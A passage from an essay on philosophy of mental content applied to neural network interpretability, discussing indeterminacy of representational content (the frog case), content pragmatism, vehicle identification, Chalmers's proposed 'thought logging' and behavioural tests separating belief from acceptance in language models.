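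The paper acknowledges that its decoder is also given the context, including the dataset. It responds that a decoder can infer the dataset from the connections with 99.8% accuracy after dropout training, but the test included only two datasets. The standard networks are a further problem for the theory. If connections determine content, the output units of these networks have a much less definite meaning than those of the dropout networks, although both kinds of network perform the task equally well.

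### Measurements and rankings

| Criterion | Verdict on the frog | What a researcher could do with a network |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | small, dark, moving thing | Measure whether the response to one concept survives the loss of the response to the other |
| Function of the producing part (Neander) | small, dark, moving thing | Measure which properties of the input change the activation |
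| Function of the using part (Millikan) | food | Measure which property had to be present for later layers to reduce the loss |
| Success at the task (Shea) | food | Measure which property makes correct outputs more likely |
| Naturalness (Lewis) | fly, on Martínez's version | Rank the concepts by judgement |
| Simplicity | depends on the vocabulary | Rank them by length or by size of weights, once someone has chosen a vocabulary |
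| Structural correspondence | none of the three | Measure how well the relations match, which may leave a tie |

The measurements used to apply Fodor's, Neander's, Millikan's and Shea's criteria require inputs on which the concepts differ. If two concepts agree on every possible input, each of these criteria gives the same result for both. Naturalness and simplicity can still produce an answer, but only by ranking the concepts, and no result from the network could show that the ranking was wrong.

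### Declining to choose

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one correct content. Frances Egan holds that a theory of how a system works describes what the system computes, and that the everyday content is a gloss researchers add for their own purposes. A biologist studying how frogs feed can say that *R* means "food", and a neuroscientist studying the frog's eye can say that it means "small, dark, moving thing". Rosa Cao's conditions for representation also leave researchers free to choose among the remaining labels based on what they want to explain.

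This fits much of what interpretability researchers do, and it lets them choose a label for its usefulness instead of arguing about which one is true. But a useful label is not enough for a lie detector. If "the model believes it" is only a gloss, someone has to specify which predictions the gloss supports and on which inputs it would fail.

Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that content pragmatism is a real alternative to the established views. These are that content is something over and above the physical world (dualism), that there is no such thing (eliminativism), or that natural facts determine it (naturalism). Neander argues that content pragmatism, when pressed, may turn out to be one of these. For example, if facts about the frog make some glosses better than others, those facts seem to determine content, as naturalism claims. If there are no such facts,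 it is hard to see in what sense *R* represents anything.

Other philosophers accept that the content is indeterminate. Daniel Dennett considers this harmless. David Papineau once held that only creatures with beliefs and desires have determinate contents, but he later abandoned this view. Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's indeterminacy is mild, more like the vagueness of ordinary words than a radical failure of meaning. He also argued that there are good reasons to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs, and that it explains why theorists have never agreed on what the frog represents.

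The standard reply is that the problem lies in the theory rather than in the frog. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts a theory as having an indeterminacy problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense support only one. This objection is fair for theories of human thought, since people usually know whether they are thinking about flies or food. It has less force for a direction in a language model's activations, because neither science nor common sense yet supports a single content for it.

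### Finding the same state twice

Egan's position requires the vehicle, the internal state itself, to be real even if its content is not. Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that the vehicles are indeterminate too. Researchers usually believe that a pattern of brain activity is real, and not an artefact of one method, because they find it again at other times, in other brains and with other tools. To find it again, they need to know what counts as the same pattern.

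Mace's example is a group of neurons that researchers make glow green whenever they are active. The vehicle might be the spatial arrangement of the active neurons, their connections, or the places to which they send signals. For a single neuron, it might be the individual spikes, their timing or their average rate. The patterns never match exactly because connections vary from brain to brain and from moment to moment, so neuroscientists average and smooth their data until they do. Mace considers this good practice, but it can merge different patterns or produce one that the brain doesn't use, so a match after smoothing doesn't prove that the vehicle was already there.

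Researchers who study artificial networks can read every number exactly, but they still have to decide which differences matter. When harmful fine-tuning rotated the truth direction in Llama 3.3 70B, nothing in the activations settled whether the result was the original vehicle in a new position or a new vehicle. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. The method's settings determine whether it splits the same activations into fewer broad features or more narrow ones, and there is no principled basis for preferring one version. They suggest that a network may have no single correct division into parts and that different divisions may suit different purposes.

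Mace adapts four conditions that Shea proposed in 2007 for identifying vehicles in artificial networks. In Shea's version, the description of a vehicle should capture how the network performs its task, leave out the particular weights and activations, apply to other networks trained on the same task, and help explain correct performance on new examples. A researcher can measure the last two by training several networks from different random starts and checking whether the proposed vehicle appears in each and predicts which new examples they get right.

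### A log of what a system thinks

Chalmers's proposal implies that a complete answer would have to include propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Researchers usually look for concepts, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", but a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that expects a war differs greatly from one that aims to bring it about.

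David Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, a system that lists another system's attitudes as they occur. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgement, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will achieve it. The idea comes from a problem David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis didn't consider this a practical task because nobody could know enough about Karl's brain, but researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network.

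Researchers still need a theory that leads from facts about the network's internals to attitudes, and Chalmers says that nobody has anything close to a complete one. Each entry in a log of those attitudes must also be put into words, so the problem of co-extensive concepts arises for every entry. Many philosophers believe that the content of a thought partly depends on the thinker's surroundings. If so, facts about the network's internals wouldn't be enough even with a complete theory. In Hilary Putnam's example, people on a distant planet have a liquid that seems exactly like water but is chemically different, and their word "water" refers to that liquid. Chalmers suggests that a log could often use a neutral description, such as "the clear liquid around here". For the frog, the entry might be "one of the small dark things around here", which commits the researcher to less than "fly" or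 "food" does.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that looking inside the network is too narrow a basis for such a log. They add that a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect whether a statement is reasonable or whether experts widely believe it. They also distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. For the length of a trial, for example, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to tell the two apart, and that researchers should vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

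Their best example is about electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's brains using signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals came mainly from other fish communicating, while prey produced signals that covered a small area. They then tested small-area signals and found a filtering mechanism they had missed. They had learned from the fish's behaviour which differences between inputs were worth testing.

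Behavioural evidence can separate belief from acceptance because the two predict different behaviour when the stakes change. It can also separate truth from what experts believe, if researchers can find a subject on which experts can be shown to be wrong. It can't separate two concepts that would lead a model to do the same thing in every situation. Quine's linguist, who had only behavioural evidence, couldn't determine whether a word meant "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts".
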